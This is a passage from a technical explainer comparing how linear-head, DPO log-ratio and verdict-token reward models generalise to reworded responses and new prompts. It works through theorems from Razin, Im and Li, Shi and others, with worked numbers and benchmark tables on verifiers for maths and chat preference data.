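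Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3 and one other token 0.3. The last term is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. For "yes" paired with "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.34 = 0.54. For "certainly" paired with "yes", ρ is 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.34 = −0.36.

The argument depends mainly on the sign of ρ. When the tokens match, ρ cannot be negative, so similar contexts raise the reward, much as they do with a linear head. When the tokens differ, the 1 disappears and the two subtracted probabilities can outweigh the rest, which makes ρ negative, so similar contexts lower the reward. These probabilities are large when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms. For example, "certainly" and "yes" can fill the same position in a sentence, so training on "yes" takes probability away from "certainly" and other alternatives.

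If the other token is "no", ρ for "no" paired with "yes" is also −0.36. The opposite of the chosen answer gets the same coefficient as its synonym because both had a probability of 0.3.

### Why "certainly" and "nope" stay tied

A negative coefficient lowers the reward of "certainly", but the ranking also depends on how the reward of "nope" changes. Suppose "no" is the rejected response and "nope" has a probability so small that it rounds to zero. With one-token responses to the same prompt, the context is always the prompt, and the change in each reward is proportional to the last column below.

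| Token | Probability | ρ with "yes" (chosen) | ρ with "no" (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.90 |
| no | 0.3 | −0.36 | 0.74 | −1.10 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| nope | 0.0 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

The step lowers the rewards for "certainly" and "nope" by exactly the same amount. With β = 1, η = 0.1, g = 0.5 and a prompt representation of length 1, each falls by about 0.005, while the reward for "yes" rises by 0.045 and the reward for "no" falls by 0.055. If "certainly" and "nope" had equal rewards before the step, they still do afterwards.

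When both training responses are single tokens, the downward movements from the softmax for the chosen response cancel against equal and opposite movements for the rejected one. The step therefore adds a multiple of h(x) to the row of U for "yes", subtracts the same multiple from the row for "no", and leaves every other row unchanged. "Certainly" and "nope" keep their logits but lose a little probability, in the same proportion, because the softmax denominator has grown.

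The log-ratio ties two responses only when both are new. After this step, it would rank "yes" above "nope" because the step changed one of their two rows.

### Longer responses can reverse the order

Longer chosen and rejected responses diverge after the first few words, so their later contexts differ and the softmax terms no longer cancel. The row for an unseen word then moves away from the chosen response's contexts and towards the rejected response's contexts, in proportion to the word's probability in each context.

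In this example, the chosen response is "A truthful reply is yes" and the rejected one is "My judgement: no". The unseen pair is "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". We consider only the final word of each response, given the opening before it. We assume the backbone represents the two agreeing openings alike, with an inner product of 1, and likewise the two disagreeing openings. The inner product between an agreeing and a disagreeing opening is 0. We also assume that after an agreeing opening, the model assigns probability 0.4 to "yes", 0.3 to "certainly" and 0.3 to some other word. After a disagreeing opening, it assigns the same probabilities to "no", "nope" and another word, respectively.

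The reward of "certainly" then changes in proportion to −0.36. For "nope", the coefficient with "no" is also −0.36, but the formula subtracts the rejected response's terms, so the reward of "nope" changes in proportion to +0.36. The training step therefore raises the reward of the disagreeing paraphrase and lowers that of the agreeing one. Good representations make this worse, because a larger inner product multiplies a coefficient of the wrong sign. With a linear head, the same similarity would have helped.

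This calculation covers two of many terms. If every word is one token, "A truthful reply is yes" and "My response would be certainly" form 25 pairs of tokens, and the total can be positive or negative. So Razin and colleagues claim only that training may lower the reward of responses that resemble chosen ones in meaning but share few tokens with them. But in their experiment with hand-written responses, the log-ratio models ranked nearly all reworded pairs in the wrong order.

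Sharing words with the chosen response raises an answer's log-ratio, but is no more reliable as a sign of correctness. A wrong answer that uses the same words in similar contexts still gets positive terms, regardless of its meaning.

The factor β² scales the whole sum. One β comes from the reward being measured and the other from the loss. A smaller β slows the change in every reward but doesn't affect the signs of the coefficients.

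### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues extend the one-step calculation to a full training run under three assumptions:

1. The hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only u or U.
2. Every response in the training data is one token long.
3. Each form has some setting of its weights that ranks every training pair correctly.

The model trains by gradient descent with a sufficiently small learning rate, and the log-ratio's reference model is a copy of the model from before training. The test pairs can have any prompts, but each response must be a single token that never occurs as a response in the training data.

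Under these conditions, the training loss approaches zero for both forms. The log-ratio's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 at every step. After enough steps, the linear head correctly ranks at least those test pairs that one particular direction in representation space ranks correctly.

The proof for the log-ratio repeats the argument about rows. A token that never appears as a training response gets no gradient on its row of U, so its logit after any prompt stays the same as in the reference model. The reward difference between two such tokens is therefore zero, which gives an accuracy of 0.5 when ties count as half correct.

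This part of the theorem holds for any representations and any starting matrix U. Even if the original language model has nearly identical rows for "yes" and "certainly", that similarity has no effect on the reward, because the reference model has it too and the log-ratio subtracts it.

For the linear head, the proof treats training as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for separating two classes with a line or plane. Each training pair supplies one input, the vector h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻), and u must have a positive inner product with all of them. Many vectors u may satisfy this. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such a problem converges to one specific direction, the max-margin direction, which belongs to the solution of

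minimise ‖u‖² subject to ⟨ u, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training pair

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The solution u* separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones with the widest possible gap for a vector of its length.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the training data also contains "sure" as a chosen response and "never" as a rejected one, and that their representations differ by (1.0, 1.0). The constraints are then 1.8u₁ − 0.2u₂ ≥ 1 and u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that meets both is u* = (0.6, 0.4). The representations of "certainly" and "nope" differ by (1.6, 0.4), whose inner product with u* is 1.12. Since this is positive, by the theorem a linear head trained for long enough will rank "certainly" above "nope".

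### Good representations are a condition

The guarantee for the linear head is useful only to the extent that u* ranks responses correctly. Suppose a different backbone gave "certainly" the representation (−0.4, 0.6), close to "no", and "nope" the representation (0.5, 0.2), closer to "yes". The first training step would lower the reward of "certainly" by 0.042 and raise that of "nope" by 0.043. The direction u* would also rank them wrongly, since the inner product of (0.6, 0.4) with the difference "certainly" minus "nope" is −0.38. The linear head would then do worse than the log-ratio, which would still score 0.5.

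So the theorem shows that linear heads can generalise to new words provided the backbone already represents the relevant similarity, and that under the same assumptions a log-ratio cannot. Razin and colleagues checked this condition for their hand-written responses by computing the max-margin direction from the original language models, before any reward training. This direction ranked the reworded pairs correctly in every case for instruction-tuned models and in roughly 97% of cases for base models.

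This is good evidence for agreement and disagreement, which a language model probably represents clearly. A subtle factual error or a slightly less helpful answer may be much harder to separate with a single direction. The linear head also loses accuracy when GPT-4.1 rewords ordinary chat responses, so the condition holds less well there.

The convergence result guarantees that the linear head will eventually rank these pairs correctly, but not how soon, and developers often train linear heads for only one pass through the data. The result also applies to plain gradient descent, whereas Razin and colleagues train their hand-written-response models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The theorem's result for the log-ratio doesn't depend on training time, because the tie is there from the first step.

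### What a trainable backbone adds

Fixing the backbone is a more serious restriction for the log-ratio, because it removes one way that meaning could affect the reward. A token's logit depends on both the context's representation and the token's row of U, so training that changes the representation can change the logits of all tokens, including tokens that never appear in the training data.

Suppose training could move h(x) freely while U stayed fixed. To rank "yes" above "no", gradient descent would move h(x) in the direction of the "yes" row minus the "no" row. The reward difference between "certainly" and "nope" would then change by

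η · g · β² · ⟨ U(certainly) − U(nope), U(yes) − U(no) ⟩

where U(v) is the row for token v. If words of similar meaning have similar rows, this is positive. With invented rows of (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.8, 0.3) for "certainly" and (−0.7, 0.2) for "nope", the inner product is 3.0, and the log-ratio learns the right order for words it has never trained on.

A real backbone cannot move each representation independently, so the true effect depends on the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues note that a trainable backbone adds hard-to-interpret terms to their formulas but does not remove the ones they identify. Their evidence that the extra terms do not cancel the mechanism is empirical. In their experiments, which trained all the weights, the log-ratio was still weaker on reworded responses.

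That settles the direction of the effect for their models, but not its size. The theorem's 0.5 describes an extreme case in which the mechanism acts alone, so it should not be read as a forecast for real reward models. On reworded chat responses, their log-ratio models did beat chance. One reason could be that the backbone also contributes. Another is that real test responses seldom consist entirely of new tokens. Their 2,000 training pairs can contain about two million tokens, which will include most common words.

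### New prompts with familiar responses

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the log-ratio from similar assumptions. They too fix the backbone and begin with one-token responses, but their test data has new prompts with the same responses as the training data.

The running example uses statements that a person with a certain trait might make. Each prompt is a question about whether the model would say a given statement, and the response is "Yes" or "No". When the trait being taught is risk aversion, the preferred response is "Yes" for a statement about playing it safe and "No" for one about enjoying large risks.

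Im and Li follow the difference between the two rewards of a new pair over the course of training. Each training pair i contributes to its rate of change in proportion to

β² · σ(−dᵢ) · S · ⟨h(x′), h(xᵢ)⟩

where dᵢ is the current reward difference for the training pair and S measures whether the two pairs share responses. If they have the same chosen and the same rejected token, S is 2. If they share only the chosen token, it is 1. If the chosen and rejected tokens have swapped places, it is −2, and if all four tokens are different, it is 0.

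These values agree with the earlier table, where the reward of "yes" changed by 0.90 units and that of "no" by −1.10, a difference of 2. "Certainly" and "nope" both changed by −0.10, a difference of 0. The same expression gives both the tie that Razin and colleagues prove for new tokens and the learning that Im and Li prove for familiar ones.

When S is not zero, what the model learns depends on the hidden representations of the prompts. Two cautious statements have similar representations and the same preferred answer, so training on one helps with the other. For a cautious and a reckless statement, the preferred and rejected answers are swapped, so S is negative. If their representations also point in opposite directions, their inner product is negative, so its product with S is positive and training on reckless statements also helps with cautious ones.

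Im and Li turn this into a theorem by assuming that prompts form clusters. There are K concepts, each with one cluster of prompts on either side of it, and Q training prompts come from each cluster. The concepts lie along perpendicular directions, all prompts share a common component, and every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred and rejected response. If the clusters are narrow enough and the responses of different concepts do not overlap too much, then with high probability the log-ratio ranks all training pairs correctly after a finite time. Its error rate on new prompts from the same clusters is then at most

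2 · K · Q² · exp( −Q^(1/4) / 6 )

This bound shrinks to zero as Q grows, but very slowly. Even with a single concept, it falls below 100% only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. Im and Li also derive a tighter bound. The simplified one is useful mainly for showing that more examples per concept help and more concepts make the task harder.

They tested that trend on Llama-2-7B with all weights trainable, using 1 to 16 personality traits. The more traits they used, the more slowly the reward difference grew, on both the training data and new statements. They also found that the traits' representations in the original model share a large component and point in nearly perpendicular directions once it is subtracted, as the theorem assumes.

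For longer responses, Im and Li derive an expression that depends on the same things as ρ: whether two tokens match, how probable each is in the other's context, and how similar the two probability distributions are. They do not prove a guarantee for longer responses.

Together, the two theorems distinguish generalising to new prompts from generalising to new wording. A log-ratio can generalise well in tasks such as labelling statements or choosing "Yes" or "No", where a few answers recur. It has trouble when responses are free text and the same idea can be worded in many ways, as is usual for a reward model. A verdict-token reward also uses a token's probability, but the token is always the same. Razin and colleagues find that this reward's training steps depend on responses mainly through their hidden representations.

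### A second cost: learning what comes next

Besides its dependence on exact wording, the log-ratio may have the disadvantage of needing more data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does, because the probabilities it has to learn are more complicated than the reward.

In the best policy for a given reward, the probability of an early token depends on how the response is likely to continue. Suppose a response has two tokens, the true reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. The reference model continues with a good token half the time after the first token A, and a tenth of the time after B. The reward doesn't depend on whether the first token is A or B, but the best policy raises the probability of A relative to B because the value of A is ln(0.5 · e + 0.5) = 0.62 and that of B is ln(0.1 ·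 e + 0.9) = 0.16.

The second token's log-ratio compensates for this, so the total for a complete response is still correct up to a constant. But the model has to learn these intermediate values from data, and they depend on the reference model as well as the reward. A linear head can learn the reward directly.

To measure the effect on estimation error, Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses. They describe the first token by d features, of which only k affect the reward, with k much smaller than d. The intermediate values generally depend on all d features, so the log-ratio can't exploit the reward's dependence on only k. With n preference pairs, the squared error in the log-ratio's reward differences is at least of order d/n once n is large compared with d². A reward model that does exploit this can achieve an error of order k · ln(d)/n.

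For d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million pairs, ignoring constants, these come to 0.001 and 0.00007, a factor of about 14. But the lower figure requires an estimator that limits the number of non-zero weights to k, and searching over all such sets of weights is generally infeasible. A practical alternative is to penalise the total size of the weights. Shi and colleagues prove that this method's error is at most of order √(k · ln(d)/n), or 0.008 here, which is larger than the log-ratio's upper bound of order d/n, or 0.001. The practical method may well do better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that it beats the log-ratio in this range.

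Developers also train linear heads on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, usually without either kind of restriction. Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on non-standard reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is specific and that the proof does not directly extend to three or more tokens, but they think the underlying point, that the log-ratio has a more complex target, is general.

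Their small experiment is consistent with it. They trained both forms from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. Both forms reached at least 85% training accuracy, and the linear head did better on unseen pairs as the training set shrank. Dependence on exact tokens could produce this result, since a smaller training set contains fewer of the words that appear in the test responses.

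In theory, though, the two explanations are distinct. Shi and colleagues give every token a feature vector and use shared weights to turn features into probabilities. If "certainly" has features similar to those of "yes", training on "yes" also raises the reward for "certainly". In their model, the log-ratio and the linear head rank one-token responses identically, whereas Razin and colleagues prove that the gap between the two is widest for such responses. Razin and colleagues give each token its own trainable row, as the final layer of a real language model does. Shared weights behave more like a trainable backbone with fixed rows. A real log-ratio model trains both the backbone and the rows, so it probably falls between the two accounts.

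## Reading the reward from the probability of a "Yes"

The idea of reading every response's reward from the same one or two tokens is older than DPO and comes from work on school maths problems.

### A reserved token for correctness

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to pick the right solution out of many attempts. They collected GSM8K, 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, had it generate 100 solutions to each one, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions per problem, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned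 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

The verifier adds only two weights to the language model. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token of the vocabulary, multiplied its logit by a learned gain a, and added a learned bias b:

score = a · ⟨U(reserved), h⟩ + b

Apart from the bias, which shifts all scores equally, this is a linear head whose vector is *a* times the reserved token's row of the unembedding matrix. The other logits remain available for predicting text, so the verifier can keep learning to write solutions while it learns to judge them. Cobbe and colleagues trained it on both tasks by adding the language-modelling loss to the squared error of the score. They repeated the original written solutions 100 times so that the two kinds of data were equally common.

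In their ablations, which changed one part of the training at a time, the joint objective worked better than training on the labels alone. They suggest that a model that understands how solutions are written can more easily tell good ones from bad ones. Starting the verifier from the fine-tuned generator also worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model, which fits that explanation.

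Cobbe and colleagues also compared a verifier that predicts correctness after every token of the solution with one that predicts it only after the last. The every-token verifier is trained with the same label at every position in a solution, so its early predictions are guesses about how an unfinished solution will turn out. This task is noisier, and the every-token verifier learned more slowly at first. But it ended up more accurate and was still improving late in training, when the last-token verifier was already overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues think the extra predictions make the model evaluate the reasoning throughout, whereas a single prediction lets it memorise which final answers are correct.

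Dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, had a similar effect. A 20% rate raised the last-token verifier to about the level of the every-token verifier, but helped the latter only a little. Much of the benefit of scoring every token therefore seems to come from reduced overfitting, which developers can also achieve in other ways.

Even the best of these verifiers may not check the arithmetic very closely. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often use coarse heuristics. Verification did not help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues did not compare the reserved token with a separate linear head, so their results are more useful for deciding how to train such a score than where to read it from.

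### Asking the question in words

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) replaced the reserved token with ordinary words. For their direct verifier, they introduced the appended question and the "Yes"/"No" loss that Razin and colleagues later adopted. This loss is ordinary next-token prediction with a one-word answer. Because the score is the probability of "Yes" rather than the word itself, the verifier can rank solutions that would all receive a "Yes".

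The verifier was also trained to write correct solutions, as in Cobbe and colleagues' work. The loss for writing solutions had a weight of 1/4 on GSM8K and 1/3 on two word puzzles: joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. This training improved verification on every task, but too much of it made verification worse.

The paper's baseline was a discriminative verifier that applies the sigmoid function to a special token's logit, much as in the 2021 design. Both kinds of verifier used Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. When each verifier picked the best of several solutions, the direct verifier did about as well as the baseline or slightly better. The paper's large improvements come from verifiers that write out their reasoning before answering.

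The direct verifier also beat one trained with DPO. Zhang and colleagues scored solutions by the DPO model's log-probability alone, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability made the ranking worse on their maths problems. Lambert and colleagues had found that the subtraction improved the ranking for all 14 models they retested on RewardBench. Whether the subtraction helps may therefore depend on the kind of responses being ranked.

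### The log-odds are a linear head

The verdict-token reward looks unlike a linear head because it goes through the softmax over the whole vocabulary. But the softmax gives "Yes" and "No" the same denominator, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

ln( π(Yes | q) / π(No | q) ) = ⟨U(Yes), h(q)⟩ − ⟨U(No), h(q)⟩ = ⟨U(Yes) − U(No), h(q)⟩

Here h(q) is the hidden representation at the end of the filled-in template q. The left-hand side is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", and the right-hand side is a linear-head reward with vector u = U(Yes) − U(No). So a verdict-token reward model is a linear head that starts from a direction the language model learned in pretraining.

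If "Yes" and "No" take all the probability, π(Yes) is the sigmoid of the log-odds. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so π(Yes) and the log-odds rank responses identically. In the earlier example, the Canberra response scores higher than the Sydney response on both, with a "Yes" probability of 0.80 compared with 0.35, and log-odds of 1.39 compared with −0.62.

Probability on tokens other than "Yes" and "No" can change which response ranks higher. Suppose one response gets 0.45 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", with the other half of the probability on words such as "The". A second response gets 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.30 for "No". The second response ranks higher by the probability of "Yes", but the first ranks higher by the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", 2.20 to 0.69. Training reduces this problem because any probability on other tokens increases the loss.

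### What still differs from an ordinary linear head

An ordinary linear head starts as an untrained vector, so its first scores contain no information about quality. The direction U(Yes) − U(No) already separates contexts where the language model would answer "Yes" from those where it would answer "No". If the model can judge answers to some extent, the score along this direction can rank responses better than chance before any reward training.

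The two forms also use different hidden representations. An ordinary linear head uses the vector at the end of the response, where pretraining taught the backbone to predict the text that comes next. When the question is appended, the backbone has to predict a verdict, so its representation probably contains more of what it can infer about correctness. A developer could append the same question to the input of an ordinary linear head, so this advantage doesn't depend on reading the reward from the probability of "Yes".

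The usual losses also differ, because the verdict loss judges each response alone. When "Yes" and "No" take all the probability and d is the log-odds, this loss on a pair is

−ln σ(d⁺) − ln σ(−d⁻)

The threshold is therefore zero for every prompt. This makes sense for maths solutions because each one is right or wrong. But in preference data, a mediocre response can beat a poor one and lose to an excellent one. It is then labelled "Yes" in one pair and "No" in the other, so the model minimises its loss on that response by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.5, which leaves a loss of 2 · ln 2 = 1.39. Bradley-Terry can bring the loss on both pairs close to zero with rewards of, for example, 10, 0 and −10. The verdict loss can still produce the right ranking here, with "Yes" probabilities near 1, 0.5 and 0.

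Finally, the score is bounded between 0 and 1. This does not affect the ranking in exact arithmetic, but it compresses differences between responses whose probability of "Yes" is already near 0 or 1, which matters when a policy trains on the reward.

### One training step

Razin and colleagues repeated their one-step calculation for the verdict-token reward, again with a fixed backbone. Let q′ be the filled-in template for an unseen response, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the templates for a training pair. One step on the verdict loss changes the unseen response's reward by

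Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · π(Yes | q′) · [ γ⁺ · ⟨h(q′), h(q⁺)⟩ + γ⁻ · ⟨h(q′), h(q⁻)⟩ ]

with the coefficients

γ⁺ = 1 − π(Yes | q′) − π(Yes | q⁺) + Σᵥ π(v | q′) · π(v | q⁺)

γ⁻ = −π(No | q′) − π(Yes | q⁻) + Σᵥ π(v | q′) · π(v | q⁻)

These coefficients resemble the log-ratio's coefficient ρ, which contained a 1 only when a token of the unseen response matched a token of the training response. Here γ⁺ always contains the 1 because the token is always "Yes". The words of the response affect the result only through the hidden representations and the verdict probabilities computed from them. Since γ⁺ lies between 0 and 2, similarity to the chosen response never lowers the reward.

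The coefficient γ⁻ lies between −2 and 1, so similarity to a rejected response can sometimes raise the reward. Suppose the untrained model would begin its answer with "The" 80% of the time, and with "Yes" or "No" 10% of the time each, for both responses. Then γ⁻ = −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.66 = 0.46. Training on "No" takes probability away from "The", and "Yes" receives a little of it. But "No" gains more, so the log-odds of a response similar to the rejected one still fall. The wrong sign comes from measuring the probability of "Yes" on its own, and it cannot occur when the two verdict tokens take all the probability. In that case, writing p for the probability of "Yes", the change in the log-odds simplifies to

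Δd ≈ 2η · [ (1 − p⁺) · ⟨h(q′), h(q⁺)⟩ − p⁻ · ⟨h(q′), h(q⁻)⟩ ]

This is nearly the linear head's formula. The factor of 2 appears because the rows for "Yes" and "No" move in opposite directions. The linear head multiplies both terms by the same g, while the verdict loss gives each response its own factor, which shrinks as the model learns that response's label.

In the earlier example, the training responses are "yes" and "no" and the unseen ones are "certainly" and "nope". If the filled-in templates have the same two-dimensional representations as before, every "Yes" probability starts at 0.5, and η is 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.148 for "certainly" and fall by 0.132 for "nope", exactly twice the changes under the linear head. Their "Yes" probabilities become about 0.537 and 0.467, whereas the log-ratio left the two responses tied.

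### Accuracy against the other two forms

The experimental results for reworded responses match the calculation. In Razin and colleagues' test with hand-written statements of agreement and disagreement, verdict-token models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, as linear heads did.

They also trained verdict-token models from the same six language models, on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH. The results below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the six models and three seeds.

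| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log-ratio | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
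| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, French | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, Spanish | 48.5 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
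| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the verdict token scored 4.4 to 8.8 points higher than the log-ratio on the three reworded test sets. On the paraphrased set, it scored higher in all 18 comparisons between models with the same backbone. On RewardBench maths, however, the log-ratio scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 24 points on average. The log-ratio also did better on code, whichever dataset the models were trained on.

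Oddly, though, training on maths lowered the log-ratio's accuracy on RewardBench maths from 73.7% to 51.5%, while the other two forms rose from about 50% to over 90%. The log-ratio's earlier success may therefore have come from something other than judging the maths. For example, chosen and rejected solutions may differ in style, and chat training may have happened to make the log-ratio favour the style of the chosen ones. Razin and colleagues leave open why the log-ratio sometimes does better under domain shifts.

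The verdict token and the linear head score much closer to each other. Over the three reworded chat sets, the verdict token averages 66.6% and the linear head 66.5%. The linear head is 3.8 points better on familiar chat pairs and 7 points better when trained on one maths collection and tested on the other. The verdict token is 5 to 7 points better when models trained on maths rank chat responses.

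That last advantage is less certain than four separate rows suggest, because all four chat sets come from the same 200 pairs, and random guessing on 200 pairs will often score three or four points away from 50%. The linear heads score slightly below chance there and the verdict-token models slightly above, so neither would be much use for ranking chat responses. The verdict-token models also gave the two responses in most of these pairs nearly equal scores. Their average reward margin was 0.21 to 0.33 standard deviations, compared with about 0.88 for the linear heads.

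### The form or the pretrained start

The verdict token and the linear head have the same advantage over the log-ratio on reworded responses. The linear head has no pretrained "Yes" direction and no question in its input, so neither can be necessary for that advantage. The more likely cause is that both forms compute the score from one hidden representation, using a vector that is the same for every response.

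A pretrained direction could still explain the differences between the verdict token and the linear head. It should help most when the test data is unlike the training data, because the model can use the concept of "correct" it learned in pretraining. The verdict token's advantage when trained on maths and tested on chat fits this prediction. The pretrained direction should matter less when the test data resembles the training data, and in that setting the linear head did better on chat and about equally well on maths.

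*GRAM*, a June 2025 paper on generative reward models, reports a similar split, with the discriminative model ahead in-distribution and the generative model ahead out-of-distribution. But *GRAM* puts two responses in the template and reads the probability of the label for the better one, instead of scoring each response separately. The log-odds are again a linear function of a hidden representation, but one that depends on both responses. Having both responses in the input may itself improve accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about a "Yes" token.

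Razin and colleagues prove that a linear head on a fixed backbone converges to the max-margin direction from any starting vector, so in theory the starting direction should stop mattering after enough training. But their runs lasted only about 310 steps, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight in the head could have changed by much more than 0.0003. The head's direction probably stayed close to where it began, and much of the learning must have come from changes to the backbone's representations. In such short runs, a pretrained start could affect the final model a good deal.

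Part of the difference may also come from training both forms with the same settings. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the two forms separately, a learning rate of 2 · 10⁻⁶ generally worked best for generative verifiers, but they used 10⁻⁷ for discriminative ones. A shared learning rate could therefore have put either form at a disadvantage.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison removes another difference, because their discriminative baseline also learned from separate right and wrong labels and produced a score between 0 and 1. The direct verifier still differed from this baseline in the pretrained direction, the question in the prompt, the tuning, and the extra training on writing solutions, but together these gave it at most a slight lead. The extra training improved verification on every task and may account for some or all of that lead. Cobbe and colleagues got a similar benefit with a reserved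 token, so the benefit does not require a verdict in words.

That result comes from training on up to 32 labelled solutions for each of about 7,200 GSM8K problems, which is enough data to turn an untrained direction into a good one. The starting point could matter more with the 2,000 or fewer pairs that Razin and colleagues used, but their comparison of the two forms also changes the loss and the input, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

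A cleaner experiment would append the question to the input and train a linear head twice on the same loss, starting once from U(Yes) − U(No) and once from a random vector of the same length. Any difference in accuracy would come from the pretrained direction. Repeating both runs without the question would show how much of the benefit comes from asking it.

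## Reward models that write a judgement before they score

A verdict-token model answers immediately, while a written-judgement reward model first writes an assessment, such as a check of each step in a solution. Many written-judgement models still take the reward from a token's probability, but that probability depends on the assessment as well as the response.

Zhang and colleagues extended their "Yes"/"No" verifier in this way. After the problem and a candidate solution, the prompt continues with "Let's verify step by step". The model writes an assessment v, and then the question and the verdict follow. A second run can produce a different assessment and a different verdict, so the method samples K assessments and averages the results:

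r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σₖ π( Yes | x, y, vₖ )

Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. They usually average 32 assessments (K = 32). As an invented example, suppose two assessments of a wrong solution find the mistake and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, while a third misses it and gives 0.90. The average is 0.35, whereas the third assessment alone would have given a reward of 0.90.

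In one example, a word problem says that two streaming services cost $10 each before a discount, but the candidate solution wrongly uses $10 as the price of both together. A discriminative verifier, which computes its score without writing anything, gave this solution 0.999. The written-judgement model calculated the price of the bundle and gave an average score of 0.0015 across 32 assessments. On a harder problem with a slip in the algebra, the discriminative verifier gave 0.827 and the written-judgement model averaged 0.438, so some of its 32 assessments probably missed the slip.

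### One response, two responses or a list

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes three formats for judging responses. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single response, for instance from 1 to 9. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses and either scores both or names the better one. In listwise judging, it ranks all the candidates together. In any of these formats, the model can write an assessment before giving its score, choice or ranking, or it can skip the assessment.

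Ranking four responses takes four runs with pointwise judging and one with listwise judging. Pairwise judging has six pairs to compare, and developers usually run each pair in both orders because the order of presentation can affect the verdict, so it takes twelve runs. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Pointwise scores can't, because each response gets a single number that doesn't depend on the other candidates. But pointwise judging gives the model nothing to compare the response with.

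### A written verifier against a discriminative one

The first comparisons on a shared backbone date from 2024 and used small models by today's standards. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of verifier from the same Gemma models on grade-school maths problems, then had each one pick the best of several solutions to problems from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The shares of problems solved, in per cent, were:

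| MMLU subject | No verifier | Discriminative verifier | Written judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The written-judgement model's lead over the discriminative verifier grows from 0.5 to 3.5 points as the problems get less similar to the training data. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the written-judgement model needed 5 candidate solutions to match the discriminative verifier's result with 32.

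The paper's abstract gives much larger improvements, such as 73% to 93.4% on grade-school problems and 28% to 44.6% on MATH. These are improvements over the generator with no verifier, so most of the gain could come from having any decent verifier, and the table is a better guide to the effect of the output form.

The two verifiers did not learn from the same information. Besides the right and wrong labels, the written-judgement model learned from assessments that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote with access to a correct reference solution. Zhang and colleagues kept only assessments that ended in the right verdict. A guessed "Yes" or "No" is right half the time, so this filter alone would let many bad assessments through, which is why they supplied the reference solution. Adding the reference improved the trained verifier, as did training on several assessments of each solution. The written-judgement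 model was also trained to write solutions, which had helped the direct verifier.

### Familiar and unfamiliar preference pairs

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a judge without a stronger teacher. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write judgements of preference pairs, and counted a judgement as good if it ended by picking the response that the dataset marked as chosen. They then trained the same model with DPO to make the good judgements more probable than the bad ones. For comparison, they trained a linear head and a pairwise verdict-token model from the same backbone and data.

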